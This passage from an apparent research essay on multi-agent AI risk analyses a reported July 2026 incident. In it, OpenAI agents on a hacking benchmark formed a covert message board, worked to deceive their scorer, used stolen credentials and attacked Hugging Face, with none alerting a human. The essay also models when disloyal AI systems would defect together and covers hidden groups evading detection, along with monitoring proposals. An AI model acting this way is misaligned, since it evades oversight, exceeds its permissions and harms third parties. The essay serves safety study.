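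If the drift ends in a takeover, it matters who makes the final choice, just as it would in a takeover with no drift before it. The drift could still be an essential part of the explanation. Suppose that over ten years people put AI systems in charge of power stations, factories and police forces. Like the war in the threshold game, this could reduce the number of attackers needed for a takeover until disloyal systems that had always held back all attacked. Faithful systems in the same position would not attack, so the takeover would depend on the systems' aims. But the opportunity would have come from many human decisions that each seemed reasonable at the time.

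### Who is to blame?

Calling a failure structural can also understate people's responsibility for it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher commenting on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, thinks the word "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. By contrast, people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Particular engineers turned off the brake in the Uber case, and in the production web, particular boards would replace their managers and governments would loosen their rules.

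The category also has vague boundaries. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* makes this point about attempts to reserve the term for risks where structure is especially important.

But explaining what would prevent a failure is different from deciding who deserves blame for it. If any team under the same pressure would have turned off Uber's brake, firing the engineers wouldn't prevent the next crash, though they might still deserve to be fired. Blame can also change the pressures a team faces. If managers had known they would be personally liable for disabling a safety system, they might have pressed the engineers to leave the brake on.

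## The tests applied to the agents of July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another on a message board they had made. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Press accounts soon described an organisation with a boss. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), for example, describes the agents forming "a sprawling hierarchy." This is one of the few real cases with enough detail to apply every test.

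*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how the agents got together. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning.

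### From a request for help to 700 attackers

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a particular program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into that way, so many agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, but they all fetched software from the same store, where they could see traces of one another. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had given up on its task used the store to post a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, the resulting message board held more than 70,000 messages and files.

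The agents soon had a way to work out any flag without solving the task, and they could have passed by submitting these flags. But from reading the ExploitGym paper, they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag the wrong way. They spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI's scorer did not perform, and attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding information about it.

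On 11 July, one agent showed a working way in. Participation among agents on the board rose rapidly from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. Early the next day, a large fraction of them stopped running, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

It is debatable whether this was defection. The agents knew the attack was outside their task, and they took control of computers they had no right to use. But they mostly wanted that control to pass a test, and there is little sign that they wanted to keep it. The case is better evidence of how AI agents work together against people's wishes than of what they would do with power.

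### Counting the agents

The roughly 1,200 instances running on the board came from one developer, OpenAI, and used only two known sets of weights. About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Under Carlsmith's rule, copies with a shared history count as one agent only if they also share a goal. Each of these agents had its own task to pass, and one agent's pass did not improve another's score. On that basis, they were about 1,200 agents with indexical goals, like Birch-2's copies. The number would be far smaller if they cared about one another's success as much as their own.

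Shared weights did help the agents understand each other. The first request for help was a string of task names and abbreviations that would baffle most people. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents grasp such messages at once, perhaps because the readers were copies of the writer working on similar problems. This makes coordination easier, and would do so even among copies that each cared only about itself.

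### Who decided to attack Hugging Face?

The supposed boss was an agent with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent its notes to this successor, which began assigning work to others. During its active periods, the successor sent roughly 10 percent of all assignments on the board, though its share fell from about 20 percent on 9 July to about 5 percent two days later. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the successor.

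That is a lot of influence, but far from command. The successor also wasn't one of the main coordinators of the attack. It sent some assignments once the attack was under way, and seems to have lost interest when these turned up nothing useful. In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) argues that observers look for a leader after the fact because a story needs a protagonist.

The agents also had the beginnings of a decision procedure. They named an owner for shared files and machines, and posted HOLD, STOP or VETO to keep others from acting. When one agent asked the board for consent to email a stranger for access to some data, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. In another case, an agent waited for an absent owner, announced a countdown, and did the owner's job when no one objected, and the owner later thanked it.

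At other times the conventions broke down. One agent complained that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD, and another noticed that many agents were ignoring one. An agent with a riskier proposal gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, then went ahead.

Under a rule like this, the result depends heavily on the deadline. Suppose 100 agents are reading the board, and each has a 2 percent chance of objecting to a plan within an hour. The chance that at least one objects is about 87 percent if the deadline is an hour, but only about 2 percent if it is 40 seconds. As the deadline gets shorter, the decision shifts from the most cautious agent to whoever makes the proposal. The agents chose their own deadlines, so an observer could not have predicted the outcome from any stable set of group preferences. Much the same was true of the simulated countries that let a random citizen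 decide.

No vote or order preceded the attack. One agent announced that a method worked, another created a place on the board to organise the effort, and hundreds switched to it from other projects. By List's standard, a group agent needs a way to form its own views from those of its members and act on them. The July agents had this for some shared files, but there is no sign that they had it for the attack, the largest thing they did. Grinbaum similarly places the board between a statistical aggregate and a corporate agent, because it had no unified way of making decisions and its membership kept changing.

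Another test is to remove the agents doing an essential job and see whether others take over. Something close to this happened by accident. By early on 12 July, all eleven agents that the investigators' analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped running. The attack then faded. This could be because nobody could replace them, because many other agents stopped at the same time, or because the attack had produced little that was useful. A new coordinator emerged on 13 July. Together with the founder's handover, this suggests that projects on the board could outlive the agents that started them, at least for a few days.

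### Volunteers with little to lose

The best evidence for a group goal is that some agents risked their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to try experiments that might end their runs. One agent agreed, reasoning that "We should obey collective," and then tried to delay the experiment. After another agent urged it to keep its promise, it seems to have gone ahead.

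Many volunteers had little to lose, however. They had already seen their flag and expected the scorer to fail them for it. Suppose such an agent puts its remaining chance of passing at 2 percent, and thinks that an experiment would raise the chances of 700 others by one percentage point each, which makes seven extra passes on average. It should volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than 0.3 percent of its own. An agent with a 90 percent chance of passing would have to value another's pass at about 13 percent of its own. (These figures are invented, but the agents did reason in roughly this way. One with a large budget left decided to end its run because its own prospects were "maybe already near zero.")

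At least one agent backed out when it had more to lose. It had been the first to suggest a way for agents to send back information about the scorer after finishing their tasks, and others took up the idea. But when its own turn came, it removed the experiment it had prepared because it thought the risk to its score was too great.

Still, self-interest doesn't fully explain the agents' behaviour. Wijk and colleagues found that agents usually shared discoveries freely, with no clear benefit to their own tasks. Explicit trades were rare, and the investigators did not notice agents steering the group towards their own tasks while leaving the general work to others. Purely selfish agents would probably have bargained more. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain much of the sharing.

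### The same obstacle in many places

The investigators had an AI model label the reasons 100 agents had for joining the attack during its peak hour on 11 July. An agent could have several reasons. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully.

| Some of the reasons for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
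| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Nearly every agent's own task gave it a reason to join. Only a quarter mentioned an assignment, and about a fifth mentioned helping others. So the claim that "the collective wanted to attack Hugging Face" adds little to a prediction based on what each agent wanted separately.

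The sudden rise in participation is harder to interpret, because two effects were probably present and the published figures don't show how much each contributed. Agents may have joined after seeing enough others do so, as people do in Granovetter's account of riots. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Hundreds of agents may also have joined because each had read that a promising method now worked.

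Experiments since July show that agents need little prompting to contact one another. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) gave tasks to 70 copies of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Half of them couldn't finish because a key they needed had supposedly gone to another agent by mistake. A configuration file listed a message board that nobody had told the agents to use. Of the 35 agents without the key, 11 posted requests for it there. When the same line of the file listed a read-only site instead, none of the 70 posted anything.

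None of the 233 agents that held keys in these experiments ever opened the board, so nobody got any help. Being stuck was enough to make agents look for others, but the rest had no reason to. In July, the board brought together agents with the same problem, and a solution for one was likely to work for many.

Small differences in instructions also matter. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents shared a storage space, and nobody told them that other agents existed. One model's agents coordinated through the space in all 50 trials. After the researchers removed an instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, the agents coordinated in 1 of 50. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of parts of the July incident, agents contacted others much more often when their instructions included a statement that they had been trained to collaborate.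 A company that gives thousands of agents the same instructions can therefore change what all of them do at once.

These results also help show whether the failure was structural. The agents' aims mattered, because if every agent in July had been faithful to OpenAI, those with impossible tasks would have reported the problem and stopped, and there would have been no attack. But OpenAI could also have prevented the attack by fixing the tasks or by giving the agents no shared store. Forbidding the agents to use a channel that was still open might not have been enough. When Wang and colleagues added a rule against messaging other agents, 39 of the 50 agents without a key still posted, though that version of the experiment also differed in other ways.

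### The wiki in May and June

Weeks before the July agents banded together, some agents with ordinary tasks had done the same, which suggests that impossible hacking tasks were not necessary for this behavior. Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues published the evidence in September 2026 in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They found about 18,000 posts by AI agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI's, on a German-language wiki that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade.

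The agents looked up facts on the web in timed tasks, usually with five rounds of questions. OpenAI had apparently meant them to read the web but not write to it. They began posting useful links on 24 May, and from 16 June they sent each other messages, shared answers and passed on ways around their restrictions. Visitors from addresses linked to OpenAI appeared on 21 June, and the posts almost stopped the next day. OpenAI has since acknowledged the incident (Import AI, 2026).

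Von Arx and her colleagues think these agents were probably a separate group from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. They could see only the posts, so they know much less about these agents' motives than the METR and Redwood investigators know about the motives of the July agents. Simon (2026) compares the two cases in *The Crowd in the Machine* and finds no documented division of roles on the wiki. Agents evidently don't need a hierarchy to share answers on a large scale.

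The wiki makes a shared tendency a more likely explanation, since agents with different tasks found different channels and used them for much the same purpose. But Simon points out that the two cases come from the same company, so they aren't independent. Agents may have discovered these channels separately because their training, instructions or surroundings were similar.

Gradualists can fairly say that this was the kind of early, clumsy failure they expect, because the agents wrote in public, under names such as "OpenAIResearcher," and people noticed. A much more serious incident began about two weeks after the posts stopped.

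### Three readings

The weakest reading is that similar systems met the same obstacle and each made the same choice. This explains well why agents started looking for help, held the same false belief about the scorer and, in several cases, invented the same conventions separately. One agent set up a personal mailbox on 9 July, and another apparently had the same idea about five hours later without having seen the first. But their later choices clearly depended on one another. An agent that ended its own run to send information to others would have had no reason to do so if there were no others to receive it.

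The agents more closely resembled a coalition, because they mostly kept their own goals, expected others to contribute, and relied on signals such as HOLD and VETO. They also had a coalition's trust problems. After one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an action nobody wanted, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures so that others could check who had written a message. The coalition was looser and more generous than the word "convenience" suggests, and shared training probably made it much easier to form.

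OpenAI could have tested whether the agents had become a collective agent by telling all of them on 10 July that the scorer checked only the flag. A collective with its own aim of gaining access to more computers would have carried on, whereas agents that just wanted to pass would have submitted their flags and left. Most of the agents probably would have left. Nobody ran this test, and OpenAI has since deactivated the main model and barred its researchers from using it.

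The agents that held back are also hard to explain as parts of a single mind. One decided that the Hugging Face activity was malicious and refused to join. Another stopped short of rebooting or deleting the company's machines but kept using stolen credentials. The agent that vetoed the email had found the way into Hugging Face, so it had its own limits but no general objection to the attack. These exceptions were rare. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

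Near-unanimity doesn't show whether the agents made up a larger agent, since a thousand copies of one model with similar instructions would tend to agree in either case. Simon prefers to describe the board as a distribution of responses rather than a single actor. That seems right for the attack as a whole, though a few small teams working on a shared project may have come closer to acting as one.

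### What the investigators could see

These findings all depend on an investigation with serious limits. OpenAI confined it to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could not run the main model. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, so some critics said nobody should call it independent. The investigators state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also credit OpenAI for inviting them back twice with more data.

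The most important limit on the evidence about collective agency is that Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read the transcripts. There was far too much text for three people to read. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They warn that it may have exaggerated how well coordinated the agents were, and they could not rule out that it lied. The agents' own talk of teams, owners and "the collective" could also lead a reader to overestimate their coordination. Counts of messages and participants are therefore safer evidence than descriptions of the agents as an organisation.

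### Halfway to a takeover?

Giving a personal opinion a few days after the report came out, Cotra felt that the July incident was more than 50 percent of the way to a full AI takeover, compared with the typical known case of cheating six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test or looked up an answer. The July agents had cooperated on a large scale, on ambitious projects that outlasted individual runs, and had worked on deceiving their scorer.

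Cotra expected that AI agents would probably be able to set up a hidden group inside an AI company within about six months. Such a group might recruit newer models, weaken the systems meant to detect it, and gradually gain control of the company as people handed over more of the work. By then governments and armies might depend on the same AI systems. Cotra also worried that later groups would hide better and that July might therefore be the last clear warning.

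The forecast gives a date six months away only for the first step, so readers who objected that most ways of seizing power would not be available to AI systems by then partly misread it. A stronger objection is that the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete a task, and that sending messages and misleading the scorer helped them do it. Critics of ExploitGym add that giving so many agents impossible tasks practically invites them to cheat.

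This objection is right about July, but it doesn't fully answer Cotra's worry, because agents whose only goal is to complete tasks can still do a lot of damage together, as these did. Cotra's story goes furthest beyond the evidence in having the group last. A passing score would have met the July agents' goal, and their projects survived for days. A hidden group that recruited its own successors would need a goal that no single score could satisfy, and members that still pursued it months later. Cotra admits that the July agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky or to plan for the long term, but thinks they easily could have if they had focused on fooling human investigators.

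### One developer's agents

The case bears only weakly on AI systems that different companies train separately. Nearly all of the agents were copies of one model, with the same kind of task, the same mistaken belief and probably some of the same training in collaboration. In the quiz experiment modelled partly on these incidents, agents running on different models mostly found answers posted by copies of their own model, and the July incidents included no comparable test of systems from rival developers. Wang and colleagues' experiment shows that another company's model may take the first step and ask for help, but all 70 of its agents were also copies of a single model.

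The agents also had unusually little to quarrel about. One agent's pass took nothing away from another's, so they had nothing to divide and no reason to fear that their partners would betray them afterwards. Alder's and Cedar's models, by contrast, would have to settle who gets the land.

Many of the agents also had almost nothing to lose if the attack failed. The systems in the threshold game had to be so sure of success because they would lose 30 in a failed attack. An agent with an impossible task already expects to fail. If it would lose 0 in a failed attack, joining is worthwhile at any chance of success above zero. For agents in that position, it makes sense that hundreds joined an attack even though they often could not explain how they would benefit. Their behavior is much weaker evidence about systems that are doing well enough under human control to have something to lose.

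## Whether the pessimist's argument works system by system

A system that is doing well under human control may behave itself only because it expects defection to fail, and this can be true of it whether or not it belongs to a group. Pessimists can therefore restate their reply without a collective chooser:

1. Some systems are disloyal and behave well because each expects defection to fail.
2. Whether it would fail depends largely on how many other systems defect at about the same time, so each system's behaviour depends on what it expects of the others.
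3. A war, a piece of news or a new technical ability can change that expectation for many systems at once.
4. Many systems may then defect within the recovery window, although none of them has changed its goals.

In this version, each disloyal system decides for itself whether to defect, rather than "the AIs" deciding together. Nobody has seen how any of them would decide once success looked likely, so a clean record is still poor evidence about each one.

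This is probably the best version of the reply for separately built systems, because it assumes little about how they are connected. But it does assume that their expectations change together.

### Passing 75 percent

In the threshold game, where an attack needs fifteen of the twenty systems, a system should join when it thinks success is more than 75 percent likely. Suppose all twenty are disloyal and share the same estimate, which rises by one percentage point a week as humans hand over more infrastructure. All twenty hold back at 75 percent and attack a week later, at 76 percent.

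Now suppose the estimates are spaced two points apart, from 19 points below the average to 19 points above it. The most optimistic system attacks when the average reaches 57 percent, and another follows every two weeks. The fifteenth attacks 28 weeks after the first. If humans need four weeks to deal with each defector, they face about two at a time.

The early attackers in this example have made a mistake, though. The first one thinks at least fourteen others will probably join it, and none does. A system that predicted the others better would have waited. If warnings come only from such mistakes, there will be fewer warnings as AI systems get better at predicting each other.

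Systems with little to lose are a more dependable source of warnings. Suppose a system thinks there is a chance r that humans will shut it down anyway, at the same cost to it as a failed attack. Staying out then pays −30r on average instead of 0, so the system should join when

10p − 30(1 − p) > −30r,

which means when p is greater than 0.75 × (1 − r). A system that is 80 percent sure of being shut down needs only a 15 percent chance of success. Developers retire models all the time, so if many systems are disloyal, some of them should have very low thresholds at any given moment. This assumes that they mind being shut down. A system that cares only about forests, and trusts its successor to plant them, may not.

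### Many systems, many warnings?

Critics expect real defections to look more like the staggered attacks. Systems from different developers will have different goals and information, and some will be more desperate than others. The first to defect should fail visibly, so people can correct the others before enough of them are ready to act.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a related reason to prefer many systems to one. (Goldstein is also one of the two researchers who treated all AIs as a single player.) Suppose each new superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system takes control, humans have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If many share control, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and humans may also gain influence by joining alliances, as small countries do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein admit that many systems might fight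 each other for a long time, with humans as the casualties.

A tenth may not be enough, because an attack in the threshold game can succeed unless at least six of the twenty systems are loyal. The table shows how likely it is that at least six are loyal if each system's loyalty is independent of the others'.

| Chance that any one system is loyal | Chance that at least six of twenty are loyal |
|---|---|
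| 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 58% |
| 50% | 98% |

If a single system would otherwise be in control, the first column is also the chance that it is loyal. So having twenty systems helps a great deal if loyalty is fairly common, and hurts if it is rare. The disloyal systems may still fail to attack together, which is quite likely if their goals conflict. But if shared training makes all twenty loyal or all twenty disloyal, twenty systems give no more protection than one.

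Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also point out that there may not be several systems for long. In their model, the leading system eliminates a rival if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the rival's development runs behind. If the leader needs 30 days to prepare an attack, a rival that is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare a defence is ready on day 18 and survives. If the leader needs only 6 days and the rival is 60 days behind, the rival has no chance. The critic's answer therefore depends on developers staying fairly close together.

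The number of warnings people get also depends on how many of the systems are distinct. Twenty distinct systems could defect separately, giving people as many as fourteen warnings before the fifteenth defection. If the twenty are four sets of five identical copies, and each set acts as one, people get at most two warnings before a third set brings the total to fifteen.

Copies do behave alike in many situations. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes thirty agents running on one model that started building a game at the same time. Eighteen gave their version of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and cheated at the same moment. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be versions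 of Claude.

Even copies of the same model can come into conflict when their instructions differ. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. They quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began killing each other's processes and locking each other out. Most runs with two older models ended in a forced lockout or never settled, which lends some support to critics who expect conflicting goals to keep systems apart. But copies of Mythos 5, one of the newest models in the study, reached a truce in 98 percent of 120 runs. In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. Disloyal systems that were equally good at making peace would presumably not ask for a human.

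### How people could waste a warning

Pessimists doubt that people would make good use of early defections. An agent that steals a password might have misunderstood its task, and a busy engineer could fix the immediate problem without asking why the agent did it. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) notes that OpenAI cleared the July agents' original message board without detecting it, and that the agents later set it up again.

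Even when people notice a warning, they can still choose the wrong remedy. Developers usually respond to bad behaviour by training against it, which might make a model loyal or just more careful to hide the behaviour. Anderson argues that adding another AI system to look for the behaviour doesn't solve this, because as long as cheating earns a high reward, training pushes models to cheat more subtly or to collude with the system that checks them.

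Anderson also thinks that whatever removes rogue groups will leave the most covert and persistent ones behind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 systems are disloyal, 90 clumsy and 10 careful. Each inspection catches 80 percent of the clumsy systems still running and 10 percent of the careful ones. After two inspections, about 4 clumsy systems and 8 careful ones remain. The careful share has risen from 10 percent to about 70 percent, which supports Anderson's point. But the total has fallen from 100 to about 12, which in most circumstances would make everyone much safer. The long-run benefit depends on what replaces the systems that were caught. If developers build the next generation from the survivors, they could soon have 100 disloyal systems again, most of them careful.

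Other systems simply wait. Waiting carries little risk for a system that expects to keep running, or that expects its successors to share its goals, but much more for one that developers may soon alter. If a system has a 10 percent chance each month of losing its goals to retraining, it has only an 8 percent chance of still having them in two years. The July agents, which were mostly trying to pass a test, give little evidence that goals can last that long.

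### What each side has to show

The point about clean records is pure logic, and no experiment will change it. Almost everything else in the dispute is an empirical question.

The pessimist's argument works only if there are enough disloyal systems to win together, their expectations shift faster than humans can respond, and their goals last long enough to make waiting worthwhile. It also needs some reason to expect disloyalty beyond the fact that the choice is untested. A new employee with the keys to a shop also has an untested choice every evening about whether to steal from it, and most don't.

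The critic can accept that many systems are disloyal, but the objection holds only if some of them act before the rest are ready, and if people then recognise the defection and find a remedy that also works on the systems that haven't yet acted. Catching a defector may persuade the others that rebellion is hopeless without making them any more loyal. That would delay a rebellion, but it would also make their good behaviour even weaker evidence about their motives.

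Some of these premises are much easier to check than others. A company can run an unannounced drill to measure how quickly it would shut down a rogue agent, but nobody has a comparable way to count disloyal systems.

### Matching the evidence to the diagnosis

The evidence worth collecting depends on which of the four diagnoses is in question.

| Diagnosis | Untested choice | Evidence that bears on it |
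|---|---|---|
| Collective agent | One, made by the group | Tests of the whole group, at the size in which it will run |
| Coalition | Each member's choice to join, relying on the others | Tests of cooperation between different developers' models |
| Correlated choices | Many, one for each system | Tests of how many models react alike to the same shock |
| Structural failure | None by an AI system, though people choose what to hand over | Whether institutions can still notice and reverse mistakes |

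Most AI companies have collected none of these. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) complained that developers tested AI systems in isolation even though the systems would soon interact. They sorted the failures that can arise from interaction into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to work together), conflict (agents with different goals fail to work together) and collusion (agents cooperate when people don't want them to).

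Tests of single members can be quite misleading about a possible collective agent. Srinivasan and colleagues studied teams and concluded that developers can't forecast a team's behaviour from how the same model behaves alone. A small gap between team and solo behaviour on one task doesn't guarantee a small gap on another. When Hammond and colleagues wrote their report, they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. The July agents have come closest since then, though they seem to have fallen short of collective agency when they attacked Hugging Face.

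Tests of small groups have limits too. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population of rogue agents that work together to break into computers and use them to run more agents. The population grows if it adds agents faster than humans shut them down, which in this model happens above the size

N = N₀ × ((1 − p₀) / (1 − p*))^(1/β).

Here N₀ is the size of the largest group that developers have tested, p₀ is that group's chance of breaking in, p* is the minimum chance the population needs to keep growing, and β measures how much extra agents help. In one example, a tested group of 16 breaks in 10 percent of the time, but growth requires 20 percent. With β at 0.035, any population above about 463 would grow, even though the tested group would have died out. Doubling β lowers the critical size to about 86.

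Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that these figures describe real systems, and nobody has measured such a threshold. Their model also covers only what agents can do, not whether they would want to rebel. But Crawley and Tanaka point to a worrying gap between use and testing. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published results for groups on related tasks cover at most 16. They propose that developers gradually increase the number of agents in controlled conditions, measure how the group's abilities grow, and repeat this for every new generation of models.

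Tests for a coalition have to include models from several developers, which makes them harder to arrange. Hammond and colleagues expect companies to hesitate for commercial reasons, and suggest that governments help through their AI safety institutes. Results from one developer aren't a good substitute. When Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, those with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. All of them ran on Claude, so the matching could reflect their similarity as much as an ability to form alliances. A test with rival companies' models would help separate these explanations, especially if a seller could profit by betraying the rest.

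To test for correlated choices, researchers could expose several developers' models to the same shock, without letting them interact, and count how many change their behaviour. According to Anderson, many agents could change suddenly if a harmful idea spread from one to another, or if they encountered the same thing in a shared environment, such as a company's shared codebase. Hammond and colleagues describe a study in which one doctored image spread through simulated networks of up to a million agents. The number of steps needed grew only with the logarithm of the network's size, so making a network a thousand times larger added the same number of steps whatever its original size.

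Anderson's scenarios don't require any agent to have been waiting for an opportunity, so the argument from motive doesn't apply to them. An AI company that had shown its models had no hidden long-term goals would still be exposed to these failures. Anderson considers them less risky than disloyal systems acting together, but thinks AI companies underestimate them. Diversity is a partial remedy. Anderson wants companies to use a different model to monitor agents, ideally one from a different family, and Hammond and colleagues suggest releasing updates gradually so that a new fault doesn't reach every agent at once.

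Assessing structural failure requires evidence about institutions, because the danger would remain even if every AI system were replaced with a faithful one. A small experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows why inspecting each system isn't enough. They had GPT-3.5, now a very old model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and checked after each rewrite whether the model could still answer factual questions about the originals. The rate of correct answers fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite, yet a reader of any one rewrite might have found nothing alarming. Managers of a hospital or ministry could find out whether it could recover from something similar by checking whether staff can still do the work with the agents switched off, and whether anyone has the authority to switch them off.

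### Rules for a population of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the possibility that human-level general intelligence will first appear in a network of less capable agents. For example, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, together producing a report that none could produce alone. It might be unclear when such a network had reached general intelligence. The paper therefore proposes tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and watching for clusters of agents that keep working closely together.

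Their plan has four layers of defence: rules for the markets in which agents trade, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole population, and outside regulation. Each agent would have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner. Before taking on risky work, an agent would deposit money that it would lose if it misbehaved. In the threshold game, a deposit worth 10 would raise the loss in a failed attack from 30 to 40 and the required chance of success from 75 to 80 percent, so deposits would have to be large to make much difference.

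The plan also includes circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, that would slow or pause agents when activity became abnormal. These seem more useful against the member-by-member version of the reply, because they give humans time to respond before more systems join in. Tomašev and colleagues want to keep some trigger levels secret, since agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them.

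Several layers of protection help only if they mostly fail for different reasons. AI systems that guard other AI systems built on the same model could easily all fail at once.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a population of agents might be easier to govern than one powerful mind, because people can observe and regulate dealings between agents more easily than thoughts inside one. This is a good argument where agents have to deal with each other through the official market, but the July agents made their own channel. Central controls also create a new target. Agents or powerful people who captured them could disable the defences or turn them against everyone else, and an attack that used to need fifteen systems might need only one. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say that many of their measures still need development.

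Others recommend testing in stages. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that agents for high-risk industries may first need to prove themselves in a sealed environment, and the Gradient Institute recommends that organisations increase a system's exposure to possible harm step by step. Staged testing should catch many mistakes and bad interactions, but it provides much weaker evidence about the motives of a system that recognises the test.

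### Two ways to get it wrong

Some critics are too quick to conclude that AI systems are safe because they don't form a collective agent. These critics may be right that Alder's and Cedar's models have no shared mind, no leader and no way to vote. But about 700 of the July agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently without ever deciding to as a group. The other three diagnoses all remain possible without a collective agent.

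The opposite mistake is to assume that systems are plotting because they could overthrow humanity together. Twenty such systems might all be loyal, or might never come to trust each other. This mistake could also make matters worse. Suppose a government concluded that all twenty were plotting and announced that it would shut them down next month. Each disloyal system that believed the announcement would put r close to 1, and its threshold would fall from 75 percent almost to zero. Those systems would then all have a reason to attack in the same month, even if they had never had a plan.
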